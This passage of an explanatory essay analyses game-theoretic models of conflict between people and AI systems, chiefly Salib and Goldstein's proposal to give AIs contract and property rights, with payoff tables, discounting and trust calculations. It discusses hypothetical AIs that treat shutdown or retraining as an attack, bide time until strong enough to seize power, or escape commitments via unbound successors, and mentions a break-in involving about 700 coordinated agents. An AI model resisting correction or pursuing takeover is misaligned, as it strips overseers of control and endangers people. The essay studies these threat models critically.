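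Goldstein also argues that a war between people and AIs would be hard to contain. Human enemies have often limited wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Each side observes the limit because it has something similar to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. That seems a lot to give up for a boundary the AIs might not care about, since people and their computers would still be everywhere else.

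### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose changing what each side stands to gain. Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner can delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns, and the police and courts will back the owner. They argue that an AI with its own goals therefore has nothing to lose by resisting. They model this as a game in which "attack" means permanently disempowering the other side, which includes a company switching off or retraining the AI.

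| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

As with the two insurers who let AI make their decisions, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

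Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right helps the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it as soon as it became burdensome.

They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small contract, such as one trading a vaccine design for computing time. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Peace then becomes the better choice for both, as long as each expects the other to keep trading.

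The calculation ignores discounting, which can make attacking the better choice however many trades are expected. If each trade counts for 0.999 of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. A one in a thousand chance after each trade that trading will stop for good has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would generally mean only that more trades were necessary, but in this example that is true only if the factor is above 0.9994. The number of trades therefore matters less than the total value of future trade relative to what an attacker could seize.

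Trust also matters, because mutual attack is still stable. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too, and nothing by waiting. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI is still weak enough for people to exploit, because a concession that requires sacrifice is better evidence of good faith than a promise.

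Research on human conflicts offers some support for the argument that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the argument plausible, but they come from groups of humans, who need much the same things and can't replace one another with machines. Even among humans, trade isn't always enough to prevent war. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

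### Who gains from the rights

An AI that can own property can also buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. But in their model, a moderately strong AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst granting rights would delay the war. They would also attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI might have to disclose how it used its computing power, and would lose its property if it improved itself without human oversight. They wouldn't grant AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves.

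Salib and Goldstein's defense of AI rights works only if war is the likely alternative. They assume the payoffs in their game, and they say that different payoffs would change some of their results. An AI that accepted correction wouldn't regard retraining as an attack, and a misaligned AI wouldn't start a war if its chance of success was too low to make seizing power worth trying. Giving either AI rights would make it more powerful without preventing a war, and might give the misaligned one enough power to make an attempt worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein think a weak AI would gain too little from rights to matter, but they admit that it will be hard to tell when an AI is about to reach moderate strength.

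The other objection is that an AI will obey a court only if it wants the court to enforce its next contract or fears the penalty. An AI that can take what it wants and defeat the police has neither reason. Salib and Goldstein agree that granting or withholding rights would make no difference to an AI this powerful. But they expect rights to matter across a wide range of capability below that level, because even a very capable AI could lose valuable resources in a war and gain from human labour. That may be true for some time, but it again depends on comparative advantage, and they accept that private law rights do little good once people have nothing to offer.

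Rights for AI systems could also prevent war and still leave people worse off. Today the profits from an AI's work go to a human owner, but an AI that owned property could keep them and would compete with people for customers, land and electricity. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy through trade with AI systems, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

### What design can change

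Developers can influence several of the conditions for peace, most directly the AI's goals. An AI with a limited goal is easy to satisfy in a bargain, and one that cares even slightly about people has a reason to spare them when it no longer needs their work.

How far ahead an AI should look is a harder design choice. A short-sighted AI has little reason to pursue a long campaign to gain power, but Thompson warns that one already in power would plunder people instead of taxing them. Which effect matters more depends on what the AI can reach. A short-sighted coding agent in a sealed environment can reach nothing worth stealing, but one that controls a bank's payment system has no reason to leave any money for later.

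Design might also ease the commitment problem. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be capable of credible commitments that humans can't make. In the three-year example, only the AI has a reason to break the deal later. If people could inspect the AI and confirm that it would accept 20 a year even after it became stronger, they would have no reason to attack in the first year. At present nobody can read such a commitment from a model's weights, and good behaviour while the AI is weak doesn't show that the AI has one. The AI would also have to be unable to escape the commitment by building a successor that isn't bound by it.

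Goldstein suggests using many different designs, so that AIs would find it harder to act together against people. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this concern, since about 700 agents running on only two models took part. But variety might also make AIs harder to understand, and Goldstein wants people to be able to predict what an AI can do and how it will judge its chances.

AI developers can't ensure through design that humans will keep their agreements with an AI. Even if the AI were certain to keep its promises, the company that owned it could agree not to delete it and then delete it the next day, and under present law the AI couldn't sue.
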